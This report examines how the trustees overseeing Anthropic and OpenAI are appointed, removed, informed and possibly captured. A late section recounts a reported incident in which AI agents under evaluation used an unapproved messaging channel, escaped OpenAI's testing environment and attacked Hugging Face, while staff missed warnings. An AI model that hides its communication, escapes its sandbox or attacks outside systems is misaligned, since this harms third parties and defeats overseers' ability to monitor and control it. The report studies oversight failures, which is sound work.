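# Accountability and legitimacy of the unelected trustees who oversee AI companies' missions

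## The trustees and what they control

Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, each give power over the company's board to people whose power does not come from ownership. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a small group of outsiders with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and removes a majority of the directors of the company, which makes the Claude models. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company that makes ChatGPT. Both bodies exist to keep a company to its stated mission. Anthropic's mission is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. This report calls both groups "trustees", though only Anthropic's have that title. None of them gained their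 position through an election, statute or public appointment.

### Why a company would want overseers without a stake

In an ordinary company the directors answer to the shareholders, as Anthropic explained when it introduced its trust in 2023. Only shareholders can elect directors, remove them, or sue them for breaching their fiduciary duties, which are the legal obligations to act loyally and carefully when managing other people's affairs. Companies also often pay directors in stock, so directors lose money when the shareholders do. Anthropic concluded that all the main mechanisms of accountability in corporate law push directors to put the shareholders' financial interests first.

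Anthropic's case for the trust rests on externalities, which are the costs and benefits of a transaction for third parties who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory. Unlike customers, workers and suppliers, the general public mostly can't bargain over how a company treats it. Anthropic expected AI to produce externalities on an unprecedented scale, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole, along with very large gains in health and safety. It argued that law and custom had not caught up. This reasoning supports giving part of the shareholders' power to people who gain nothing from a higher share price.

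This is a good argument for reducing shareholders' control, but it does much less to settle who should have that control instead. Shareholders who choose bad directors lose money and can then choose better ones. Trustees are deliberately given no financial stake so that they are free of that pressure, but this also removes a check on them. If they choose badly, defer too readily or stop paying attention, the people harmed have no obvious way to replace them. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays CNBC's reporting, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that their votes do not depend on any economic stake.

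So the trustees lack the usual form of accountability, and something else has to supply it. Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Every part of that definition does some work. An annual report on which nobody can act gives the public something to read and no hold over the people who wrote it. A power to dismiss is close to useless in the hands of someone who never learns what the trustees did. For any body of trustees, the definition comes down to four practical questions:

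- Who appoints the trustees?
- Who can remove them?
- Who can see? This covers what the company must show the trustees and what the trustees must show anyone else.
- Who can sanction them, whether by taking them to court, overruling them or stripping them of their powers?

Most of the answers to these questions about the directors of Anthropic or OpenAI involve the trustees. The same questions are harder to answer about the trustees themselves, and some of the answers involve the company they oversee.

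### The legal forms

Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies under Delaware law. A PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial returns, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. This gives the board a legal basis for giving up revenue to benefit people other than shareholders. Anthropic said in 2023 that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public or change their incentives. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the implications for companies worth trillions of dollars are largely untested in law, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly.

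Anthropic adds a trust, the LTBT, to the PBC structure. In an ordinary trust, the trustees hold property for particular beneficiaries and owe them fiduciary duties, which the beneficiaries can enforce in court. The LTBT is a purpose trust, so its trustees manage it to achieve a purpose instead. That purpose mirrors the company's own, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, a Yale law professor and two law firm partners who helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel. Humanity is supposed to gain from the trust but is not a legal beneficiary that can sue to enforce it. Delaware's statute allows a trust agreement to name enforcers instead, and this one names the company and groups of its shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

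The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit corporation. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of such corporations.

### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and the offering brought a new voting structure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary filing of October 26, described five classes of common stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a guide to the revised prospectus, lists the same five.

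| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of directors outside Class T | None |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board | None |
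| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Investors get very little control for their money under this arrangement. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion from Class A shares when it announced the closing of the offering, and the holders of all Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid about $26.0 billion more for Class N shares, which have no ordinary vote. The founders exercise their special powers through one share and the trust through another, and neither share carries a claim on profits.

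The trust controls the company mainly through its Class T share. When the trust began in 2023, it could elect one of five directors, and that number grew over time and as Anthropic raised money. The board now has seven seats. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report based on an early copy of the filing, the trust elects four directors, and Class F and Class A holders together elect the other three. Two of those three are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board. Since the Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares combined, the founders can decide all three elections when they vote together. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, concludes that the trust and the founders can together fill every seat.

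"Four of seven" needs a qualification. According to HeadTopics' account of the filing, the trust elects only three directors outright. It also helps nominate a seventh director, whose vote could break a tie, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which HeadTopics expects the founders to control. HeadTopics is an aggregator that rewrites other outlets' stories, so its account calls for some caution, but the detail fits Anthropic's own wording at the front of the filing, where the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. If the account is right, the trust acting alone can fill three of the seven seats, one short of a majority.

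Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its board, and controlled companies don't need an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, says Anthropic is using that exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

The right to elect most of the board gives the trust a majority only when its seats are filled. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post about the charter as it stood before the listing, loops (2026) counted three trust-elected directors on October 7, 2026, and one trust seat empty since a resignation in May. The other three seats were filled, so the trust had elected only half of the sitting directors, and under that charter the chief executive breaks ties. The trust had been without its majority for more than four months. It also had a vacancy among its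 own trustees, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported was still unfilled on October 21.

The trustees' main power is choosing directors. They can dismiss the chief executive only through the directors they elect, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Popular AI notes that Anthropic expressly states in the filing that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They do advise the company's leaders on major decisions. The company must also give them advance notice of certain actions, and loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Under an agreement that Morley and colleagues describe, the trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect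 customers' confidential data or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit.

A trustee who is convinced that Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model can ask questions and warn people. If enough of her colleagues agree, they can replace directors, and the new board can instruct the chief executive or find another one. This is a slow way to stop a product launch, but the standing threat of removal may work better, since directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to listen. Anthropic hoped for this kind of influence in 2023, when it said it expected the directors to make the important decisions and a majority of them to feel accountable to the trust as well as to the shareholders.

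The founders exercise their power through the Class F share. Each continuing founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses it, and if they cannot form a majority, Popular AI reports, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. Issuing more Class A stock does not dilute the 50.1%. Unlike the trustees, the founders have a financial stake in the company. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares for each of them at the end of September 2026, including certain options and stock awards, which is a small fraction of the total. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's stake at only about 2%, a figure The Information attributed to a person close to the company.

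Founder control can end. A founder can lose membership of the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or giving the others "cause" for removal, and the Class F share starts to lapse once two or fewer founders or their successors remain. After that, KSL reports, the board will split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, an arrangement companies once favored as a defense against hostile takeovers.

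The role of Class E is the hardest part of the structure to determine. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Information before the filing, described Class E as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the full text that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On that reading, Class E is one of the more important parts of the filing, even though it has no economic rights and votes on only a few matters, because it gives the founders a way to overrule the trustees that they do not have alone.

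### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it kept the nonprofit in charge. It announced the current structure on October 28, 2025.

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, "as well as the power to remove" them. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, points out that only the power to appoint is exclusive. Others may therefore be able to remove a director whom the Foundation wants to keep, but they would gain less by doing so because they could not choose the successor.

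The Foundation controls OpenAI Group and also owned 26% of it, worth about $130 billion, when the restructuring closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI presents this as aligning the nonprofit's resources with the company's growth. Anthropic, by contrast, insulated its trustees from the share price. The Foundation's directors are still trustees in the relevant sense, because its wealth belongs to a charity and not to them, but the charity does better when OpenAI Group does better.

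On safety, OpenAI's rules are stricter than the ordinary PBC form. When the directors of its PBC decide a safety or security issue, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic describes its directors' duty as the usual balance, which gives some weight to shareholders' returns. The effect of OpenAI's rule depends largely on who decides whether an issue concerns safety or security. The timing of a product launch, for example, is easy to present as a commercial matter, and then the ordinary balance applies.

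The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) holds the most direct power of any trustees at either company. It reviews safety and security practices in developing and deploying models across OpenAI, and it can require protective measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the PBC's. He may observe every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives all the information that the directors regularly receive, plus anything further they get on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026) accepts that safety oversight was a critical responsibility for the nonprofit to keep, but writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval. The word reflects doubt about how the power works in practice more than about the written terms.

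A plainer reason for doubt is that the Foundation's board oversees a PBC board with nearly the same members. At the time of the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance." Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the two boards virtually identical. The OpenAI Foundation has since added two business executives to both boards. It has also appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's original trustees, to its own board and to the SSC. He attends the PBC's board as a non-voting observer, the OpenAI Foundation announced. He and Kolter are the two directors who serve only the Foundation, the minimum OpenAI had promised Delaware it would have within a year. The others sit on both boards, so if the Foundation's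 board dismissed the PBC's directors, most of its members would lose their own PBC seats.

### Both companies against the four questions

Anthropic's trustees and the directors they elect are different people, which gives the trustees some distance from the business, but the trustees cannot stop a release themselves. OpenAI's trustees can, but most of them also sit on the board whose decision they would be overriding. It is hard to say in the abstract which arrangement is better, because that depends on whether OpenAI's trustees are willing to use their veto and whether Anthropic's trustees learn of problems before a launch.

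| Question | Anthropic's LTBT | OpenAI Foundation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the trustees? | The sitting trustees, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive | The sitting directors of the Foundation |
| Who can remove them? | Fellow trustees, by not renewing a one-year term | Fellow directors |
| Who can see? | Trustees may request company information, with exceptions; the public gets a commentary by the trust in the company's annual report | The SSC's chair sees what the PBC's directors see; Delaware's attorney general gets notice of significant governance changes |
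| Who can sanction them? | The company and qualifying groups of shareholders can enforce the trust; a large enough supermajority of shareholders can amend it | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |

The entries on Anthropic's trustees follow the design that Morley and colleagues described at the outset. Outsiders have had trouble checking whether that design still holds, because the trust agreement was not public in early October 2026, when loops called on Anthropic to publish it. The commentary appears at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company writes about itself and plans to issue every year.

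OpenAI and Anthropic handle appointment and removal in almost the same way, with existing trustees choosing who serves. They differ in who can sanction the trustees. The elected attorneys general of two states have that power over OpenAI's trustees, while at Anthropic it belongs to the company and its shareholders, whose interests the trust exists to counterbalance.

A founder-controlled company such as Meta has no separate trustees who choose directors for the sake of a mission. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, holds about 60% of the votes, according to the investor service Webull, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him. But he also has a large holding of his own, which loses value whenever theirs does.

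## How trustees choose their successors, and who can remove them

Anthropic chose the first trustees of the LTBT, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. Such self-perpetuating boards are common among American nonprofits, and the OpenAI Foundation has one too. Morley and colleagues compared the trust's selection process to the way hospital directors take office.

### Anthropic's rule

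In Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the 2023 announcement, the company said that its board had picked the five founding trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. For everyone after them, the procedure runs as follows:

1. A seat opens because a trustee's one-year term ends or because a trustee leaves early.
2. The sitting trustees consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, and must consider their views.
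3. The trustees vote on who gets the seat. The company has no vote.
4. The new trustee serves for a year, after which the others decide whether to keep her.

Morley and colleagues said the short term was meant to make trustees face frequent re-evaluation by their peers. It gives trustees a regular chance to drop a colleague who has stopped paying attention, but it also means that a trustee who annoys her colleagues can lose her seat within a year, even if she annoyed them by doing her job well. Money should matter less to her, since trustees hold no equity and Anthropic pays them only for their time and service.

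In 2023, neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said how the trustees would handle a disputed renewal or whether a trustee can vote on her own renewal. They also did not say whether the other trustees can remove her mid-term, how many terms she can serve, or how quickly the trust must fill an empty seat. The trust agreement, still unpublished in early October 2026, presumably covers at least some of this.

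People outside the trust have no ordinary way to vote a trustee out. Anthropic's "failsafe" does let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a way to fix a failed experiment, and did not describe it as a way to replace a particular trustee. It also set the required supermajority to rise as the trust gained power, which made the failsafe harder to use. In the charter that applied before the listing, loops found no provision for other shareholders to override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished agreement.

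### Nine trustees in three years

Neil Buddy Shah is the only one of the five founding trustees still serving. He has chaired the trust since it began, so if the one-year rule has applied throughout, his colleagues have renewed him at least three times.

| Trustee | Background | Time on the trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organization | 2023 to present |
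| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organization | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global development charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, later head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 |
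| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 to present |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of California's Supreme Court | January 2026 to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 to present |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist and former dean of science | October 2026 to present |

The dates for Matheny and Christiano come from *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. The plan at the time was to elect replacements "in due course." The first, Fontaine, joined the three remaining trustees fourteen months after Christiano left.

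The announcements imply that the trust has not had its full five members since December 2023. Bahl and Robinson left as Cuéllar arrived, which reduced the trust to three. Bernanke's appointment brought it back to four, but within weeks Cuéllar resigned to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Stubbs then filled one of the two empty seats. Financial Express, citing the revised prospectus, reports that the trust is still meant to have five members.

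Anthropic gives peer review as its reason for one-year terms, but the public cannot tell whether the trustees have ever used their power to drop a colleague. The departures of Bahl and Robinson are the only possible examples. Anthropic (2026) announced that they had "concluded their terms" and published warm statements from both. They had served for more than two years and may have wanted to stop, or they may have lost a vote.

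### Does the trust need AI safety experts?

The founding trustees included Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI alignment, and Matheny, who had worked for years on the risks of emerging technologies. Their successors come from other fields. Fontaine worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, and Anthropic expects him to contribute to its research on AI's economic effects. Cuéllar's background was the closest to Christiano's and Matheny's, since he had co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, but he stayed for less than seven months.

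Stubbs knows AI mainly as a scientist who uses it, not as a specialist in the dangers of advanced AI. Kahn notes that Stubbs has written about how hard it is to reproduce AI-assisted research when a model can give different answers to the same question. He was also senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences until a few weeks before his appointment, and in that role helped secure access to Claude and other models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

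In its filing for the public offering, Anthropic put AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants trustees to have. None of the four trustees in office after Stubbs's appointment built a career in AI safety. thezvi, who read the same filing, thinks the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

The trust responds that it now needs trustees with public experience. When Cuéllar joined, Shah argued that AI was becoming a decisive factor in competition between countries and that the trust needed leaders who understood this. When Bernanke was appointed, Shah named "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" as the standard for trustees. Anthropic made a similar case for Fontaine, arguing that AI will affect global health, international security and democratic institutions, so the trust should draw on people who know those fields.

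It is a reasonable answer for the trustees' main job, which is to choose directors and advise executives rather than test models. Someone who has run a large public institution in a crisis may be better than a career alignment researcher at judging whether a chief executive is leaving something out. But the trustees also have to decide what information to ask for, and someone who doesn't know how a dangerous model might hide its abilities may not think to ask about it.

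The directors have similar backgrounds to the trustees. According to the Reuters report *Who controls powerful AI?*, republished by The Standard of Hong Kong, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consisted, at the time of the filing, of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both. Narasimhan has relevant experience, since he runs a company in an industry where safety failures kill people, but neither man is an AI specialist. So none of the trustees or committee members has AI safety as their main field, and the people who know most about the risks are the managers and researchers they oversee. Appointing one specialist to the trust's empty fifth seat would answer much of the criticism.

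### The OpenAI Foundation

The formal rules don't fully determine who can remove a board's members, as OpenAI's history shows. In November 2023 the directors of the OpenAI nonprofit fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted and investors pressed hard. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* Neither the employees nor the investors had a vote on who sat on that board, but they could threaten to leave OpenAI with very little worth governing.

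OpenAI's replacement board began with three members chosen in the settlement: Bret Taylor, who still chairs it; the economist Larry Summers; and Adam D'Angelo, who had also sat on the old board. These three, and the directors who joined after them, appointed the later members.

The OpenAI Foundation announced the 2026 appointments of David Vélez and Robin Vince together. Vélez founded Nubank, a Latin American digital bank with more than 135 million customers, and Vince runs BNY, an American financial services company. Both worked at Goldman Sachs, where Vince spent 26 years and was at one point chief risk officer. Taylor said their experience would be invaluable as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world. That is a good reason to put them on a company's board, but a weaker one to put them on the board of the charity that controls the company. They joined both boards, and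 so took on any conflicts between the two roles.

Before his appointment, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked for the US government on testing advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said its governance is stronger with people who challenge prevailing assumptions. He still works for the government as a senior technical adviser, and in that role he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

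Christiano's appointment shows that a self-perpetuating board can appoint a likely dissenter, although this board had outside encouragement. He took the second of the two Foundation-only seats that OpenAI had promised Delaware, and the Foundation linked his appointment to the commitments that came out of the attorneys general's reviews. The promise did not require a safety researcher, so the Foundation deserves some credit for choosing one.

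In neither announcement did the Foundation explain who had nominated the new directors, how the vote went or how long they would serve.

### Five seats and three allies

A small example shows why the missing details matter. Suppose a self-perpetuating board has five seats and decides by a simple majority of the votes cast. Members A, B and C are allies, while D and E usually disagree with them. The five members' terms end one at a time.

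| Voting rule | Vote on D's or E's seat | Vote on an ally's seat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone votes | Allies win 3–2 | Allies win 3–2 |
| Nobody votes on their own renewal | Allies win 3–1 | 2–2 tie |
| Everyone votes, but winning takes four votes | Neither side can win alone | Neither side can win alone |

Under the first rule, the three allies renew one another's terms and replace D and E with other allies as their terms end. The allies go from three of the five seats to all five without breaking any rule.

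Barring trustees from voting on their own renewal is a safeguard only if an incumbent loses her seat when the vote is tied. Suppose A, B and C are allies on a five-member board, and incumbents stay until the board agrees on a successor. A, B and C each keep their seats through 2–2 votes, while D and E lose theirs 3–1, so the allies end up with all five seats.

If a tie does unseat the incumbent, the order in which terms end can decide who controls the board, which is a poor way to choose who oversees a powerful company. Suppose A's term ends first. The vote ties and A leaves, so B and C now face D and E. If D's term ends next, B and C can outvote E and give D's seat to another ally. But if B's term ends next, D and E can outvote C, remove B and take control of the board.

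Suppose instead that all five terms end on the same day and the sitting members vote on every seat. D and E lose 3–1, the votes on A, B and C tie, and the board has no members left. Nobody would want that, so the two sides would probably trade votes and renew everyone. This protects D and E but makes it very hard to remove anyone.

Longer terms slow this down. With one-year terms, every seat comes up within twelve months, so three allies need at most a year. With five-year terms and one seat up for election each year, they need two to five years, depending on when D's and E's terms end. That gives outsiders more time to notice, and one of the allies might leave or change her mind. But a bad trustee can also stay for five years, unless the board can dismiss her earlier.

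A term limit forces A to leave eventually, but it won't loosen her group's hold on the board unless a second rule stops departing members from voting on their successors. If A can vote, she and her allies will choose another ally 3–2. If she can't, the remaining trustees are tied 2–2.

Consulting the company does not change any of these counts, because the company does not vote, but its recommendation may still break a tie between the trustees. For example, D might accept a candidate the chief executive recommends to avoid leaving a seat empty. A veto would give the company much more power, because the allies could not replace D and E without its agreement.

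Vacancies can also reduce the number of votes needed to choose a trustee. Assuming the LTBT decides by simple majority, two people were enough to choose a new trustee whenever only three were serving. If it also bars trustees from voting on their own renewal, each of the three depended on the other two, and one objection would have tied the vote. The remaining trustees gain influence when a seat is empty, and they control how long it stays empty.

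### Continuity, takeover and drift

The best argument for letting trustees choose their successors is that every obvious alternative gives the choice to someone the trustees may have to resist. Shareholders and executives would each pick people who favor them. A government could use appointments to make the company serve its political ends, though American law has given some protection against this since 1819, when the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from remaking Dartmouth College's board. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it wanted the trust to withstand "end runs" when the stakes are high, and there are fewer ways to get around a board that fills its own seats.

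Letting a board choose its own members protects it from hostile buyers and shareholder revolts, which have to go through formal procedures, but does little to protect it from people the company cannot operate without. At OpenAI in 2023, outsiders had no vote on who sat on the board, but they still got its membership changed.

The other traditional argument for letting trustees choose their successors is continuity, which the LTBT's record supports only modestly. Four of the five founding trustees had left within about two and a half years, so Shah now holds most of the trustees' knowledge of the trust's early decisions. Staggered terms of several years would probably have preserved continuity better than the right to choose successors.

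The usual objection to letting trustees choose their successors is that people choose colleagues who resemble them. The LTBT only partly fits this pattern. Its four trustees are from different fields: a global health executive, a national security expert, an economist and a physicist. But all four hold senior positions at American institutions, while the stated purpose of the company they oversee is to benefit humanity.

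Drift is the more serious problem here. The trust's purpose has stayed the same, but its membership has moved away from AI safety through a series of appointments that were each easy to defend. Nobody outside the trust had to approve the change. A hospital board can drift too, but regulators inspect hospitals, donors can stop giving, and patients can go elsewhere. When the LTBT fills a seat, the only outsiders it must consult are Anthropic's chief executive and directors, and the trust had elected three of the six directors in office in early October 2026.

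## How management, founders and investors can capture trustees

Trustees are captured when they come to serve the people they oversee, or another interested party, instead of the mission. This seldom involves bribery. A trustee may owe her seat to the chief executive's recommendation, or know only what the company's managers tell her. She may serve with those managers on another board, or expect the staff to quit if she overrules the managers. In each case, she can follow every rule and sincerely believe she is independent.

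Outsiders find capture hard to recognize, because trustees who never overrule management may have given up or may agree with it. Open disagreements are the best evidence, and AI companies have had very few.

### Influence over appointments

Anthropic's executives have no vote on new trustees, but the trust must consult the chief executive and the directors. Their influence is probably greatest early on, while the trustees are shortlisting candidates. If the chief executive remarks that a candidate would be hard to work with, the trustees may drop her without a vote. Nobody outside would know, because the trust announces only the people it picks. Nothing public suggests that this has happened.

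Executives can also offer a trustee a future job. Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 for a senior job at Anthropic. There is no public sign that he had been lenient with the company, but his move showed the remaining trustees that such jobs exist. A trustee who wants one has a reason to stay on good terms with the executives who hire for them, even if trustees are banned from holding equity. A cooling-off period of a year or two before trustees can join the company would help. Any limits the trust agreement already places on such moves did not prevent Cuéllar's.

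The directors whom the trustees elect are also open to influence. Unlike the trustees, they can own Anthropic's stock. The trust elected Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and Anthropic's lead independent director, and Chris Liddell. Hastings holds 9,410 shares through stock awards, Financial Express reports. A charitable fund he established also expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, and Liddell had a proposed purchase of $3 million. These holdings are ordinary for directors and tiny beside the roughly 240 million shares each founder holds. But Anthropic argued for the trust on the grounds that the usual incentives, including pay in stock, push directors to side with shareholders.

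The trustees may also have less freedom in choosing directors than their voting rights suggest. loops noticed that Anthropic's pre-listing charter referred to a "Voting Agreement" that the trust appears to be party to. The agreement was not public in early October 2026, but loops thought it might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If it does, some of the bargaining over the board happened before the current trustees arrived.

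If HeadTopics is right that the nominating committee can veto the seventh director, the veto would give Anthropic's management more direct influence. If the committee rejected a candidate who would challenge the chief executive, the trustees could propose a milder one or leave the seat empty. An empty seat would leave a board of three directors chosen by the trustees and three whom the founders can choose.

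If the chief executive still breaks ties, as he did before the listing, an empty seat would suit the founders, and the trustees would have to compromise. If he doesn't, a deadlock would hurt both sides and the bargaining would be more even. A director who can avoid removal as long as the committee protects her also has less reason to fear the trustees.

Daniela Amodei's seat on the nominating committee is better documented than the committee's veto, because KSL's Reuters report took that detail directly from the filing. One seat does not give her control of the committee, but the other members would need courage to approve a director whom the company's president and board chair opposed. An independent committee with the same veto would limit the trustees' legal power just as much, but it would be much less worrying.

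### Dependence on the company for information and staff

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a better test of trustees' independence than Anthropic's trust, because there is at least some record of what it has done. Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts what its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Many other times it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and some of those requests also caused delays. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

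Kolter's testimony is evidence against the view that the committee exists only on paper. Most outsiders could not have known about the two formal requests, and questions that delay a release can matter as much as a veto. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and he did not publicly explain when or why it had intervened. His testimony would fit either a two-day delay over a missing test or a two-month delay over a serious danger. The lack of pushback may mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

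The committee's members are all part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The Foundation had hired people for its grantmaking and general operations but had no chief executive as of early September 2026. Under the restructuring agreements, the PBC must provide the resources and personnel that the nonprofit reasonably needs, so the company pays for its own oversight and the committee has to ask it for help.

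Not For Private Gain is a critic of OpenAI, and a lack of public evidence doesn't prove that the committee works without help. It may borrow analysts from the company, who could help it understand technical reports. But those analysts would still depend on OpenAI for their pay and promotion, and might be reluctant to write that their managers had missed something. Staff whom the committee hires and can protect would be safer.

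The incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, is the hardest test of this arrangement so far. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from OpenAI's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For the purpose of oversight, the important question is how many chances OpenAI's staff had to alert the committee. Not For Private Gain's account shows several:

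- The agents began exchanging messages through an unapproved channel on May 12. A team at OpenAI noticed that month but did not understand the significance.
- On June 27, staff connected suspicious activity with the evaluation that was running, but advised that stopping it "was not required."
- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.
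- The attack took place over the following weekend. OpenAI did not realize for about a week that its own models were responsible, and then only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

Not For Private Gain could not determine whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions to continue. The committee may have known and judged the risk acceptable, but it seems to me at least as likely that it knew nothing, because the staff closest to the problem did not think it was serious.

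Kolter has the right to see what the PBC's directors see, but that would not necessarily have helped. If employees treat a warning as routine and never send it to the directors, he doesn't get it either. He needs an independent source, such as employees who can approach the committee without going through their managers.

The timing of the committee's reviews may be another weakness. Kolter testified about delays to models before release, but the agents did their damage during internal testing. The committee's remit covers development as well as deployment, so it had the authority to ask about tests. But part-time members who concentrate on the final review will learn about problems in testing late, if at all.

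OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe to release, did not make the committee's role clearer. It dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, so it did not mention that the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board or can stop a deployment. The framework makes an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. An employee who followed the framework would have reported to that group and could have overlooked the trustees.

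After the incident, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. On August 18 the company announced new safeguards, promised to update the framework and took steps to slow training of new models. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. Not For Private Gain welcomed the changes but objected that OpenAI should have revised its rules earlier, not in response to a serious incident. The same objection applies to the committee, because overseeing an investigation cannot make up for the lack of oversight in May and June.

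The limits of the committee's power are also unclear. As of September, OpenAI had not publicly explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision or released the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain cites OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon as an example of a decision the committee may or may not have reviewed. If managers can determine which decisions fall under the committee's authority, they can keep a matter away from it without having to defy a veto.

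Paul Christiano's appointment has since addressed one of the group's complaints, that the Foundation had gone ten months without naming a second director who sits only on its own board. He has the background to notice when a technical explanation doesn't make sense. But because he has kept his government job, he brings the committee more expertise than time for oversight.

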